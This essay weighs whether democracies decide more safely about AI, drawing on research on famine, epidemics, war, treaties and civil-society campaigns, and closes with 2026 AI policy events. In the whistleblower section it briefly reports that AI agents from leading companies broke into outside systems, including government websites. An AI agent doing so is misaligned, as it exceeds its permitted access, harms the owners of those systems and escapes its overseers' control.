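The V-Dem Institute asks thousands of experts to rate countries' elections, courts, media and other institutions. In its 2025 report, which covers 2024, it counted 91 autocracies and 88 democracies, the first time in more than 20 years that autocracies had outnumbered democracies. It found that 45 countries were becoming more autocratic and 19 more democratic. Freedom House, which produces its own ratings, reported that freedom declined in 60 countries in 2024 and improved in 34, the 19th consecutive year of overall decline. The Economist Intelligence Unit's democracy index for 2024 was the lowest since it began in 2006.

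The most quoted V-Dem figure, that 72% of the world's people live in autocracies, depends heavily on how V-Dem classifies India, which has about 18% of the world's population. V-Dem classes India as an electoral autocracy, but other experts dispute this. If V-Dem classed it as a democracy, the figure would be about 54%.

The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng raised a more general doubt in 2024. They looked at facts that do not depend on expert opinion, such as how often ruling parties lose elections, and found little evidence of a global decline in democracy over the previous decade. They suggested that experts may have become more pessimistic, perhaps because of the news. Carl Henrik Knutsen and other V-Dem researchers replied that they found little sign of such a bias, and that simple counts miss subtle damage. For example, a ruling party that takes over most television stations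 and still loses an election has weakened democracy, but its loss counts as evidence of democratic health in Little and Meng's data.

The decline is probably real in many countries, including Turkey and Hungary during the 2010s, though its global size is uncertain. It began years before capable language models existed, so AI cannot be its main cause. But the decline means that AI is arriving when many of the institutions that would have to control it have already weakened.

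### From foreign threats to weaker checks

Foreign threats give leaders a reason, or an excuse, to escape the checks on their power. Three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Congress authorised military force against those responsible, with only one member voting against. Presidents relied on that authorisation for more than 20 years, even to fight groups that did not exist in 2001.

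AI has already featured in a milder use of emergency powers. On the day he returned to office in January 2025, Trump declared a national energy emergency, citing hostile foreign actors and the electricity that new technology would need. The Interior Department then cut environmental reviews of energy projects, which could take one or two years, to 28 days at most. Faster permits for power plants don't threaten democracy by themselves, but a government that believed a rival was months away from superintelligence could use the same argument to justify much more, such as taking over AI companies, making their research secret or silencing employees who raised concerns. Davidson thinks it is extremely dangerous to respond to fast-moving crises by giving one trusted leader the power to act quickly, tempting as that may be.

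Weaker checks can then make the foreign threat worse. If courts and legislators cannot stop a leader, they also cannot hold the leader to a promise, so rivals have less reason to trust any agreement. Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes at home and gives rivals more to fear. Rivals then speed up their own programmes, and the government can cite this to justify further emergency measures. Talk of a race can provide a similar justification without a formal emergency, as it did in the campaign against state AI laws.

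This loop sometimes stops. In July 2025 Ukraine's parliament removed the independence of two anti-corruption agencies, which the government justified partly as a way to remove Russian influence. Thousands of people protested despite the war, the European Union objected, and parliament restored the agencies' independence nine days after removing it.

In the past, war also gave citizens bargaining power. Britain extended the vote to all adult men and many women in 1918, partly to recognise the millions who had fought or worked in war industries. If drones and automated factories replaced most soldiers and war workers, a government could claim emergency powers to fight a foreign enemy while needing much less from its own citizens.

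## Whether democracies make safer decisions about AI

Some kinds of government may be more prone to careless decisions about AI than others. Yoshua Bengio (2023), in *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, argues that authoritarian governments are especially likely to use powerful AI unsafely. Bengio is a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, the method behind today's leading AI systems. The argument has three premises:

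1. Rulers who face no checks and balances trust their own view of a situation too much.
2. They care more about keeping and increasing their power than about preventing harm to their people or to humanity.
3. Both faults make unsafe decisions about powerful AI more likely.

The third premise is more convincing for misuse of AI than for loss of control. A ruler who mainly wants power has an obvious reason to use AI for surveillance and repression, but should also fear losing control of an AI system, since that could permanently end the ruler's power. An authoritarian government might therefore misuse AI freely and still be careful about loss of control, if it understood the danger.

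An argument like Bengio's doesn't show that more democracies would make the world safer or that democracies should win an AI race, though people often treat it as support for both claims. Democracies might decide well at home and still fight other countries, and a government that decides well in calm conditions might decide badly in a race.

### How far democracies resemble Bayesian reasoning

Bengio compares dictators to machine-learning systems trained by maximum likelihood, a method that picks the explanation that best fits the data and ignores the others. He says democratic decisions are more like Bayesian reasoning, which combines all plausible explanations, weighting each by its probability.

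The difference matters most when the less likely explanation would be disastrous if true. Suppose a new AI model is 60% likely to be safe, in which case releasing it is worth 10, and 40% likely to be dangerous, in which case releasing it is worth −100. A ruler who acts on the more likely explanation expects to gain 10 and releases the model. A Bayesian weighs both possibilities, expects 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 100 = −34, and doesn't release it.

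A simple majority vote would also get this wrong, because it would release a model that 60% of voters think is safe and 40% think is dangerous. Elections on their own are closer to maximum likelihood than to Bengio's ideal, because the most popular option wins and the others are ignored. Coalitions, committees, courts and second chambers come closer to the ideal, since they sometimes let a worried minority force a change. However, a veto protects the existing rules, whether or not they are safe. If companies may release models unless a law stops them, they can still release dangerous ones when the legislature is deadlocked.

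Bayesian reasoning gives more weight to better evidence, whereas elections count an expert's vote and a misinformed one equally. The majority can still be right, because individual errors can cancel out. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that if each of 101 voters independently has a 55% chance of being right, the majority is right about 84% of the time. With 1,001 voters, it is right more than 99% of the time. But if each voter has a 45% chance, a majority of 101 is right 16% of the time, and adding voters lowers that chance further.

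Porter and Gibbons, in *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, doubt that most voters are above the 50% threshold on complicated questions, and point out that the right answer is often not on the ballot. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, are more hopeful. They cite work by Lu Hong and Scott Page in which diverse groups of problem-solvers outperformed less diverse groups whose members were individually better. Porter and Gibbons reply that diversity helps only if the members are competent enough. Voters must also think independently, which becomes less likely if millions of them consult the same few AI assistants. Bengio's comparison describes careful deliberation well, but democracies allow such deliberation without guaranteeing it.

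### Famine and overconfident leaders

Mao Zedong's Great Leap Forward is one of the cases that best fit Bengio's first premise. Mao launched the campaign in 1958 to collectivise China's farms and industrialise the country rapidly. Local officials who were afraid to admit failure reported enormous harvests, and the state took grain based on those reports. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the campaign in 1959, Mao dismissed him and continued it. Tens of millions of people died in the resulting famine.

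The economist Amartya Sen argued that elections and a free press prevent famines. *Gimme Shelter* (Ahlbom and Povitkina, 2016) quotes his description of political freedoms as "the real force behind the elimination of famines". India's history supports this claim. A famine in Bengal killed two to three million people in 1943, under British rule, and India has had nothing on that scale since independence. There are smaller exceptions, such as Malawi, where a food shortage killed at least several hundred people in 2002 under an elected government.

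Famines are unusually visible, though. In 1989 Sen and Jean Drèze calculated that India's ordinary death rate exceeded China's by enough to cause more extra deaths every eight years than the Chinese famine had. These deaths came from everyday poverty and disease, and they seldom made headlines or brought down a government. Cremer and Kemp, who defend democracy as a protection against catastrophe, likewise say that it prevents famine but not malnutrition. Voters might therefore respond well to an AI accident with obvious victims but badly to a slow loss of human influence.

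Elected leaders can be overconfident too. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the American and British governments spoke with near certainty about weapons of mass destruction that did not exist, and the US Congress authorised the war by large majorities. Cremer and Kemp cite the US president's power to order a nuclear attack alone as another example of unchecked judgement in a democracy.

Democratic checks did more to expose the mistake over Iraq than to prevent it. Official inquiries found that the intelligence had been wrong, and voters took control of Congress away from the president's party in 2006. The ability to expose and correct mistakes is a large advantage with AI if early mistakes are survivable. If the first serious mistake is irreversible, democracies are safer only to the extent that they are less likely to make it.

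### Deaths in disasters and epidemics

Bengio's second premise, that unchecked rulers put power before safety, fits a standard theory of why democracies protect their citizens. In *Democratic Regimes and Epidemic Deaths*, McMann and Tisch (2021) explain that a dictator can stay in power by rewarding a small group, such as army officers or wealthy allies. An elected leader needs millions of supporters, too many to reward privately, so it is cheaper to provide things that benefit everyone, such as clean water or a warning system.

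Two earthquakes are often used to illustrate the theory. Probe International's *Disaster Politics* (2010) notes that an earthquake in democratic India killed more than 20,000 people in 2001, while a slightly smaller one in undemocratic Pakistan killed more than 80,000 in 2005, although Pakistan was slightly richer at the time. The comparison is imperfect because the Pakistani earthquake hit steep mountains and destroyed schools during morning lessons, whereas the Indian one struck on a public holiday.

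Larger studies avoid some of these coincidences of timing and place. Kahn (2005), in *The Death Toll from Natural Disasters*, examined 73 countries between 1980 and 2002 and found that democracies suffered fewer deaths. Rich countries also suffered fewer deaths, despite having just as many disasters, so researchers have to separate the effect of democracy from that of wealth.

McMann and Tisch report one of the largest effects of democracy. Using records of epidemics from 1900 to 2019, they estimate that the most democratic countries have about 70% fewer deaths per epidemic than the most authoritarian ones, other things being equal. They attribute the difference to fair elections and to legislatures and courts that can restrain the executive. They did not expect free speech and free association to help overall, because people can also use those freedoms to spread false information or organise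 against health measures.

If authoritarian governments hide deaths, the true advantage of democracy could be larger. But about a third of the recorded epidemics were cholera, which governments have known how to prevent for over a century. The 70% figure mostly reflects whether governments use established remedies, and there is none yet for a dangerous AI system.

Ahlbom and Povitkina found that the benefit of democracy depends on how well the state works. They compared the number of people affected per natural disaster in 125 countries. Before any adjustments, each extra point on a ten-point scale of democracy was associated with about 36% fewer people affected. (The paper gives 56.5%, which comes from misreading the coefficient.) After adjustments for wealth, population and other factors, the difference fell to about 13% and was no longer clearly distinguishable from chance.

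The average relationship reverses in countries with weak institutions. Ahlbom and Povitkina also rate the quality of each country's institutions from 0 to 10, based on corruption, law and order, and the competence of officials. In their model, an extra point of democracy goes with 38% fewer people affected where institutions score 9, 15% fewer where they score 6 (roughly Poland's level), and about 30% more where they score 2. They found no effect when individual countries became more or less democratic over time, perhaps because both democracy and infrastructure change slowly. An elected government that cannot hire people who understand AI may therefore be no safer than an authoritarian one.

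### Concealment

Authoritarian governments at first seemed to handle Covid-19 better than democracies. In *Fighting the Disease or Manipulating the Data?*, Knutsen and Kolvani (2022) compared official death counts with estimates of how many more people died than usual. The table shows averages up to September 2021, and the last row is the sum of the first two.

| Covid-19 deaths per 100,000 people | More democratic countries | More authoritarian countries |
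|---|---|---|
| Officially reported | 116 | 39 |
| Unreported | 51 | 152 |
| Estimated total | 167 | 191 |

Authoritarian countries appeared to do better mostly because their official figures left out deaths. In Tanzania, where the president declared the country free of Covid-19 in May 2020, estimated deaths were more than 1,000 times the official figure. However, once Knutsen and Kolvani adjusted for other differences between countries, democracy had no clear overall link with actual deaths. Democracies did better only among countries with capable states. Some of the estimates come from a statistical model that uses ratings of political freedom, so they are not fully independent of what the study was testing.

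*Manipulation of Information in Times of Crisis* (2026), by Ariel Karlinsky and Moses Shayo, helps separate the effect of elections from that of other checks on government. According to Gizmodo's *Roughly Half the World's Governments Underestimated Covid Deaths by the Millions*, the study covers 134 countries, which officially recorded 5.08 million Covid-19 deaths in 2020 and 2021 but had about 12.47 million. Governments misreported more where they faced fewer constraints, and also where they held elections during the pandemic. The study does not claim that either caused the misreporting, and there is some evidence that democratic governments with an election ahead report deaths more truthfully. Still, the pattern makes sense, because an election gives a government a reason to hide bad news, while independent courts, auditors and journalists make it harder to hide.

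Two nuclear accidents in the autumn of 1957 show how much a democracy can hide about military programmes. In September a tank of radioactive waste exploded at a Soviet plutonium plant near Kyshtym. The government moved about 10,000 people away over the following two years, at first without telling them why, and did not admit the accident until 1989. In October a reactor that made material for British nuclear weapons caught fire at Windscale. Britain announced the fire and banned the sale of milk from about 500 square kilometres of farmland. But the prime minister, Harold Macmillan, withheld the full report on the causes, fearing it would damage nuclear cooperation with the United States, and the public did not see it until 1988.

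The British public learned much more than Soviet villagers did, enough to avoid contaminated milk but not enough to judge whether the weapons programme was being careless in its hurry. If governments take over AI projects and classify them, democracies could lose much of their advantage where it matters most.

### The democratic peace

The best evidence that more democracies would mean a safer world comes from research on war. Immanuel Kant suggested in 1795 that citizens who have to bear the burdens of a war will be slow to agree to one. The narrower modern finding, known as the democratic peace, is that established democracies almost never fight each other, although they fight other states fairly often.

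The pattern of peace between democracies is very strong. Kosuke Imai and James Lo calculated in 2021 that a hidden cause would have to be 47 times as common among pairs of democracies as among other pairs of countries to explain it away. Critics doubt the interpretation more than the pattern. Henry Farber and Joanne Gowa argued that the peace appears mainly after 1945, when most democracies were allies against the Soviet Union. Erik Gartzke credited markets and economic development rather than democracy. There are also few cases to test the theory on, because wars are rare and democracies were rare for most of modern history.

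Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks tested one possible restraint on war between democracies, public opinion, in a 2013 experiment. They asked people in Britain and the United States whether their country should attack another country that was developing nuclear weapons, a situation close to preventive war over AI. Support was about 20 to 40% lower among people told that the target was a democracy. Public opinion may therefore restrain a democracy from attacking another democracy's AI programme, but it would give less protection to China's.

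Cremer and Kemp argue that citizens are generally more cautious than their governments and show little support for using nuclear weapons. But public support depends on the question asked. In a 2017 study by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, almost 60% of Americans approved of a hypothetical nuclear strike that would kill two million Iranian civilians and spare 20,000 American soldiers.

Even on a generous count, only five of the nine nuclear-armed states are democracies: the United States, Britain, France, India and Israel. Of the 36 possible pairs of nuclear powers, ten are pairs of democracies, and these do not include the United States and China, the United States and Russia, or India and Pakistan. India and Pakistan both had elected governments when they fought over Kargil in Kashmir in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons. Pakistan's army planned the operation, and its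 elected prime minister had little control over it, so the war is evidence that elections alone are not enough to prevent war.

More democracies outside the United States and China would probably reduce the number of wars, but they would leave the main AI rivalry in place. A change in how either of those two countries is governed would affect the danger from AI more than ten new democracies among countries that do not build advanced systems. Becoming a democracy can also be dangerous. Edward Mansfield and Jack Snyder found that states with weak institutions were more likely to go to war during an incomplete transition, although critics reply that this result depends on a handful of cases from before the First World War.

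### Whether democracies keep their promises

If democracies made more credible promises, they would find it easier to negotiate limits on AI and to reassure a rival that they would not abuse a lead. In 1994 Fearon, who explained how commitment problems lead to war, proposed a reason why their promises might be more credible. Leaders who back down from a public threat look incompetent or dishonest, and their own citizens may punish them, a penalty political scientists call an audience cost. If voters can remove a leader more easily than a dictator's subjects can, a democratic leader risks more by making an empty threat, so other countries should take democratic leaders' threats, and by the same logic their promises, more seriously.

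Experiments show that people disapprove of leaders who break their word, but there is less evidence that this makes governments more credible in practice. In 2012, Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser re-examined the data on military threats and found that threats from democracies worked no better than others. Marc Trachtenberg looked through a dozen historical crises for cases in which audience costs decided the outcome and found hardly any. Weeks showed that some dictators face audience costs too, because generals or party leaders can remove them from power.

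The evidence on alliances is also divided. Brett Ashley Leeds found that democracies were less likely than other states to violate their alliances in wartime, but great powers were more likely to do so. Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch concluded that democracies may be less reliable allies because their policies change when different groups win power. The United States is both a democracy and a great power, so these studies give China little reason to trust it more than any other rival.

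The 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme is a discouraging precedent. The United States left it in 2018 while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. Leaving fulfilled Donald Trump's campaign promise to abandon the commitment his predecessor had made to Iran.

A promise not to use AI to dominate other countries would be especially hard to enforce through voters. A leader has a selfish reason to keep a promise if

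p × V > g

where p is how much breaking it would raise the chance of losing office, V is the value of staying in office, and g is the gain from breaking it. If V is 100 and p is 20%, the promise survives any temptation worth less than 20. But decisive AI could make g enormous. Voters might also welcome the domination of a hated rival, in which case p would be negative and the election would reward the breach. The people that the promise was meant to protect live abroad and cannot vote.

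Journalists, legislators and employees make it harder for democracies to cheat on agreements in secret for long, an advantage that does not depend on voters. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons but ran a huge secret weapons programme for almost two decades, which would have been harder with a free press. A rival can therefore be more confident that a democracy is keeping an agreement today than that its next government will keep it.

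### Porter and Gibbons' objection

Porter and Gibbons doubt that democracy is always the best system for reducing existential risk, and they identify three weaknesses. Voters have little reason to study politics, because one vote almost never changes the result. For the same reason, holding irrational beliefs does them no harm, and their friends may punish them for changing their minds. Politicians who want to win the next election favour benefits that arrive before it.

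Porter and Gibbons start from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own place in it. Rawls thought they would insist on equal political rights. Porter and Gibbons argue that people who did not know which generation they belonged to would worry greatly about extinction, and would want to keep other political systems available in case one prevented it better. Such systems could give more influence to better-informed citizens, for example, or choose legislators by lottery. Every system would still have to protect the other basic liberties.

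Porter and Gibbons compare the choice to betting on a horse race after seeing only one horse, which has three legs in casts. The other horses might be in worse condition, but there is no particular reason to expect it. They do not deny that today's democracies outperform today's authoritarian governments, which weakens their objection to Bengio. They think some untried system might do better than both. If advanced AI arrives within years, no country will have time to invent, test and adopt such a system. Replacing a government's basic rules during an AI race would also create new risks.

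The objection about short-term thinking is harder to dismiss. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra studied US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 and found that voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on disaster preparation. They estimated that each dollar spent on preparation saved about 15 dollars of later damage. Safety work on AI is also a kind of preparation, and voters don't see the harm it prevents.

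Porter and Gibbons accept that short-term thinking is a problem under every political system, and a dictator who fears a coup next month has an even shorter horizon than a president. They also describe most existential risks as distant, improbable and complicated. AI is complicated, but many researchers consider its dangers neither distant nor improbable, so voters and politicians may find it easier to care about them than about an asteroid strike a million years from now.

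Some scholars attribute the peace and prosperity of democracies to liberal institutions, such as independent courts and protected rights, rather than to voting itself. If they are right, a democracy that keeps its elections but weakens its courts may lose most of its safety advantage. Elections would still matter, because judges have little protection against a ruler whom nobody can remove.

### AI companies in a democracy

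The companies with the most capable models are American, so most of the danger comes from a democracy. This is consistent with democracies making safer decisions, partly because a country with safer projects can still produce more total risk if it has more of them. If an American project were half as likely to cause a disaster as a Chinese one, but the United States had four times as many projects at the same level of capability, the United States would still account for twice as much danger as China.

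Executives, not citizens, decide what AI to train and when to release it, and they answer to investors and boards. Bengio's premises could apply to them too, since a founder who controls a company may be overconfident and may put its survival ahead of public safety. Bengio warns that a few people controlling superhuman AI would have more power than anyone in history, which would contradict the basic principle of democracy. Porter and Gibbons add that powerful interests often capture elected officials, so companies can also influence the rules meant to restrain them.

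Defenders of democracy can reply that the United States at least has courts, journalists and campaigners who can challenge the companies. This helps only if the government is willing and able to act on what they find. The American record so far is stronger evidence for a modest version of Bengio's claim, that democracies have better tools for making AI safe, than for the claim that they use those tools.

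### China's AI rules

China has regulated AI faster than most democracies. It published draft rules for generative AI services in April 2023, issued the final version in July, and brought them into force in August. The European Union's AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to entry into force. Chinese companies whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the government.

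The rules came quickly, but their content is less reassuring. A technical standard from February 2024 lists 31 risks that developers should test for, starting with threats to "core socialist values" such as calls to overthrow the state. Loss of control is not on the list, although a non-binding national framework mentioned it later that year. The 2023 rules also exempt systems that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public, even though a dangerous model could do great harm before any release. This roughly fits Bengio's second premise, because the rules protect the government's power first.

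California acted more slowly, but its law deals more directly with catastrophes. In September 2024 its governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on the safety of advanced AI, and a year later he signed a weaker one. The new law requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. No emergency has yet tested either country's rules.

Speed also carries a risk, because a government that can impose a good rule overnight can drop it just as quickly, and outsiders have little chance to object. In early 2020 the Chinese authorities built a hospital in Wuhan in under two weeks, and their strict lockdowns contained the virus for a long time. In December 2022 they abandoned most controls within weeks, while many old people still lacked enough vaccine doses. Hong Xiao and colleagues estimated that about 1.87 million more people than usual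 died in the next two months.

Democracies can respond quickly in a crisis. McMann and Tisch found that nearly all countries responded quickly to Covid-19 whatever their political system, except for seven that the virus reached in its first months. Other researchers found that democracies waited for more deaths than other countries did before imposing lockdowns. Cremer and Kemp warn against using emergency powers to speed up responses. They cite a study of natural disasters that found more deaths where governments used more emergency powers, even after adjusting for the severity of the disaster. But the powers may not have caused the deaths, because governments may use more of them when a disaster is worse in ways that the adjustment misses.

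### Whether a democracy should win an AI race

A reader can accept all of Bengio's argument and still oppose a race, because haste could make a democratic project as dangerous as an unhurried authoritarian one. The case for racing also depends on the claim that the authoritarian project will go ahead at full speed whatever the democracy does.

The argument that it is safer for a democracy to win the AI race also assumes that the winner will remain a democracy. If a country has a 1% chance each year of losing its democratic institutions, it has about a 26% chance of losing them within 30 years. A leader with far better AI than anyone else might find those institutions easier to remove, so the true chance could be much higher. Even if the institutions survived, citizens of other countries would have no vote.

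If a race were unavoidable and one side were certain to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a democratic winner would probably be better, because its citizens might be able to correct its mistakes. But Bengio does not want any single country to have that advantage. He warns that all of humanity could be in danger if one democracy controlled the most advanced AI and a political upheaval crippled that democracy. He therefore proposes that laboratories in several democracies share the work and balance one another.

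## How civil society restrains governments and AI companies

Civil society can put pressure on a government at any time, not only at elections. Groups outside government change dangerous policies mainly by revealing information, making it politically harder to do nothing, supplying expertise, and building contacts between hostile countries. Campaigners against nuclear weapons and ozone-destroying chemicals used all four methods. Historians still disagree about how much they achieved, because the governments that changed course usually had other reasons as well.

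### Revealing information: the Baby Tooth Survey

By the end of 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had tested more than 200 nuclear weapons, mostly in the atmosphere. The fallout contained strontium-90, a radioactive substance that collects in children's bones and teeth because the body treats it like calcium. That December a group of scientists and other citizens in St. Louis, Missouri, began asking parents to send in their children's baby teeth. *Incisors in the heartland*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reports that local children born in 1963 had on average about 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as those born in 1950.

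The organisers sent their data to President Kennedy's science adviser, and the physician Eric Reiss presented results to the Senate in support of a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. When Kennedy announced the treaty in July 1963, he spoke of "children and grandchildren with cancer in their bones". The Senate approved it by 80 to 19. According to PeaceVoice's *Baby teeth collected six decades ago will reveal the damage*, strontium-90 in baby teeth then fell by half in four years.

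Kennedy was already seeking a test ban, as PeaceVoice acknowledges, and the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both superpowers. The US Atomic Energy Commission and the United Nations also ran large programmes to measure fallout, and *Collecting data on a global scale* (2024) credits both programmes and the survey with helping to bring about the treaty. Missouri Encyclopedia suggests that the survey probably also contributed to President Eisenhower's earlier pause in testing. Its results can't have done so, because the pause began in 1958 and the first results came out in 1961. The survey probably strengthened support for a treaty that Kennedy already wanted.

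The Partial Test Ban Treaty reduced the radioactive fallout that had worried parents, but the arms race continued. The United States carried out more nuclear tests after 1963 than before, almost all of them underground.

### Raising the political cost: the nuclear freeze

In 1980 the defence researcher Randall Forsberg launched a campaign for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The campaign planned to win over peace groups first, then major interest groups and the public, and finally to make the freeze an election issue, as the historian Wittner describes in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*. In June 1982 up to a million people marched in New York. Voters in nine of the ten states that held referendums that year approved a freeze, and the Democratic Party later included it in its presidential platform.

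According to *The SDI*, a study of the American anti-nuclear movement, President Reagan's officials set up an interdepartmental group in 1982 to counter the movement's influence on public opinion. At a Wilson Center event, Wittner argued that public pressure made the administration drop plans to deploy the neutron bomb in Europe and favour the "zero option", under which both superpowers would give up their medium-range missiles. A retired American arms negotiator and a former editor of the State Department's historical records broadly agreed with him but differed on important points.

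The timing suggests that European protesters deserve much of the credit for the zero option. Wittner's *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement* traces the first signs of an effect to early 1981, when West European leaders were pressing Reagan to negotiate. Reagan proposed the zero option that November, months before the New York march. Some of his officials liked it because they expected the Soviet Union to refuse, which it did. The proposal became a treaty in 1987 only because a new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, accepted it.

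The rival explanation credits American military strength. George Bush claimed in 1992, "We said 'peace through strength', and it worked." Wittner replies in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* that Gorbachev and other former Soviet leaders denied being overawed, though they would have been reluctant to admit it. Peterson (2011), in *Peace through strength*, finds the literature unbalanced, with Reagan's historians largely ignoring the political threat from the movement and histories of the movement relying on its members' memoirs. The campaigners probably influenced what Reagan offered more than what Gorbachev accepted. They never got the freeze itself, and Reagan won 49 states in 1984 against an opponent who supported it.

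### Supplying expertise: the ozone treaty

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland showed that CFCs, chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. British scientists reported a hole in the layer above Antarctica in 1985. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* says these two discoveries prompted international action. Benedick (2005), the former chief American negotiator, also told the Senate that scientists played a critical part.

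GESDA's *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago* describes the scientists as an "epistemic community", the political scientist Peter Haas's term for experts who agree on policy goals as well as facts. They gave governments a shared account of the problem before the evidence was complete. Countries signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 and agreed to halve their use of CFCs before researchers had settled what caused the ozone hole. Governments later tightened the treaty, which has halted 99% of global production of ozone-depleting chemicals, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018).

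Falkner (2005) describes in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* how chemical companies first opposed a binding treaty to limit CFCs and later supported it. DuPont, the largest producer, made about a quarter of the world's CFCs in the late 1970s, and Dialogue Earth notes that in 1980 it patented a way of making the leading substitute. In *There's Money in the Air*, Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) argue that DuPont's interests shaped the treaty, along with the ozone hole and the threat of American regulation. CFCs were becoming less profitable, and a worldwide limit would create a market for substitutes. Some of the regulatory threat came from civil society, because the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had sued the US government in 1984 to make it act.

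The ozone treaty is the most successful of these cases, and the one where industry had the most to gain from agreeing. AI companies have no harmless product to sell in place of a more capable model. They may still share one of DuPont's motives, since a company that expects limits anyway would want its competitors to face them too.

### Building contacts: the Pugwash scientists

In July 1957, 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia, to discuss nuclear weapons. The conferences became regular, and their most studied influence is on missile defence. Soviet leaders at first considered defences harmless, but from 1964 American participants argued that each side would respond to the other's defences by building more missiles. In 1972 the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited each country to two defended sites.

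In *Unarmed Forces*, Evangelista uses Soviet archives and interviews to argue that Soviet scientists took this argument from Pugwash to their own leaders. He makes a similar case for the test ban, and a Physics Today review of the book finds his argument powerful. Many observers still think such groups had negligible influence. Mikhail Millionshchikov, who led the Soviet participants, credited Pugwash proposals with six agreements in 1972, but he had an interest in saying so. The Soviet Union also had practical reasons to limit missile defences, since its own system around Moscow worked poorly and the United States was about to build a better one.

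One reader of *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, a case study on the Effective Altruism Forum, warned in the discussion against judging unofficial diplomacy by one of its greatest successes. The example shows that such contacts can work but gives little evidence of how often they do.

Evangelista's most useful idea for AI is that the structure of the Soviet state made it very hard for outsiders to reach its leaders, but allowed a leader who listened to change policy at once. The physicist Evgeny Velikhov became a close adviser to Gorbachev shortly before he took power in 1985. Physics Today's *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War* recounts that Gorbachev's first nuclear initiative was to stop Soviet tests in August 1985, and that he extended the pause through 1986. Velikhov also helped American scientists from the Natural Resources Defense Council install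 earthquake sensors near the main Soviet test site, which Soviet governments had long resisted. But the United States kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in 1987.

### AI whistleblowers and SB 53

Most evidence about dangerous AI is inside companies, so outsiders depend on employees to reveal it. California's 2025 law on advanced AI, SB 53, protects some of them. It forbids developers from punishing these employees for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or about a breach of the law. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

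These protections have large gaps. They cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, which leaves out contractors and most engineers. They do not cover disclosures to journalists or the public. California's older laws protect any employee who reports lawbreaking, but much dangerous AI research is legal. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal whistleblower bill in May 2025, and campaign groups were still urging Congress to consider such protections in September 2026.

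That month Jacob Coxon, who had worked on pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the companies were "gambling with our lives". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. SB 53 would probably have given Coxon little protection, because he did not work on managing risks and he issued his warning publicly.

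An Anthropic insider's resignation post was viewed more than 100 million times within days, according to *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (The News International, 2026). The article gives the post too much credit when it says that it brought three senators together behind one bill. Senators must have been negotiating before the post, because Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, was already expecting a bill within days on 10 September, the day after it appeared. The talks had stopped by 29 September. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, quote the Republican negotiator, Ted Cruz, as saying that the parties had not agreed on a text.

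*September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how companies changed their conduct that month. Amodei called for slower progress days after Coxon's post, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed the same day. On 25 September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, and it later decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. On 29 September the leading companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump that promised outside auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings.

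Coxon's warning may have hastened these decisions, but the companies had a more direct reason to act, because their AI agents had been breaking into outside systems. OpenAI's agents had reached American and Australian government websites. Employees had already warned OpenAI about weak oversight of testing, but the New York Times reported that executives dismissed the warnings to keep releases on schedule. Internal warnings seem to have the most effect after an accident makes them hard to ignore.

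### The November statement on Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses the company of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control, and concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, reports that the organisers also accuse Anthropic of dropping its unilateral commitments to pause and lobbying to weaken safety bills.

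The signatories included AI safety researchers, critics who focus on present harms, and people who want AI built as fast as possible. A complaint from such a broad coalition is harder to dismiss as one faction's. Some signatories had commercial interests. Thomas Wolf, for example, co-founded Hugging Face, which distributes freely downloadable models that compete with Anthropic's.

The statement had no visible effect on investors. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people had signed it by 24 November, but that the share sale raised over $81 billion, the most in history. Twelve days after the statement, Anthropic announced the pretraining delay. The company may have been responding to its critics, but a decision of that size could easily have been under discussion for more than twelve days, and nobody has produced evidence of a link.

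### Public opinion and the 2026 midterms

In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred speed. In an exit poll in November 2026, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but more named the cost of living, corruption and the war with Iran (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #85*). Because people could name several factors, the 56% figure doesn't show how many would have voted differently if AI had not been an issue.

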